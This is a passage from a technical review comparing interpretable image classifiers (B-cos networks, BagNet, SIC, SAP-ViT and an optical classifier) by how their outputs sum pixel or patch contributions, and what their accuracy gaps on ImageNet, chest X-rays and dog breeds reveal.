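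The contributions also come from the encoded amplitudes rather than the raw pixels. The encoding subtracts each photograph's average colour and rescales the result, so changing one pixel changes the amplitudes across the whole photograph.

### How much each design adds up

These designs satisfy the three claims from the first section to very different degrees. The table includes a linear classifier for comparison.

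| Design | Exact sum for one image | Terms that ignore the rest of the image | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Over pixels, plus a bias | Yes | One per pixel |
| BagNet | Over patches | Yes | One fixed function for all patches |
| Convolutional B-cos network | Over pixels | No | No |
| SIC | Over similarities or pixels, plus a bias | No | Only the support vectors |
| SAP-ViT | Over last-layer patches, plus a bias | No | Only the final class weights |
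| Optical classifier | Over encoded amplitudes | No | One per pair of amplitudes, before dividing by the total light |

Only BagNet and the linear classifier add up separate pieces of evidence. The optical classifier is unusual because its weights are fixed but its terms still depend on one another.

### From accuracy to strategy

The B-cos ResNet-50 is only 0.2 points less accurate than the standard one, so a network can do well on ImageNet when its output is an exact sum of pixel contributions that mostly fall on the right object. This similar accuracy doesn't show that the standard network reaches its answers the same way, since networks with almost the same accuracy had completely different pixel sums in the conversion experiments.

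Even identical class scores wouldn't settle the question. In the toy transformer that Schaffer and colleagues analysed, the patch scores can be higher on the object, higher on the background, or almost equal everywhere, while the class scores stay the same.

Arya and colleagues suggest that conventional networks may be closer to interpretable ones than people had thought. After one extra pass of training, the conventional networks' maps resembled those of B-cos networks, and a ResNet-50 converted from trained weights reached 76.6%, compared with 72.7% from random weights. This is good evidence that the two kinds of network can use many of the same features, though they may combine them differently.

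A large loss of accuracy is more informative if the restriction caused it, rather than poor training. The smallest B-cos transformer lost 10.3 points when trained from scratch but only 1.0 after conversion, although its units followed the same formula in both cases. Most of the 10.3-point loss therefore came from training.

BagNet's restriction is much tighter. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, a BagNet with 17-pixel patches scored 2 points below the standard network on chest X-rays and 25 points below it on dog breeds (62.3% against 87.2%). Better training might narrow the gap on dog breeds, but it probably wouldn't close it. The standard network very likely tells breeds apart using information that a sum over such small patches can't capture.

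Tongloy and Jomtarak tried to separate the limits of their optical hardware from the limits of adding up evidence. On the ten-class photographs, a linear classifier on raw pixels reached 59.7% accuracy, and the optical classifier averaged 72.3%. Replacing the optics with an unrestricted linear map of about a million weights, while keeping the squaring step, raised accuracy only to 75.7%. A small convolutional network with about 26,000 weights reached 85.4%. Most of the remaining gap to the convolutional network therefore seems to come from relying on fixed weights for pairs of pixels, although the large map may also have overfitted the 2,644 training photographs.
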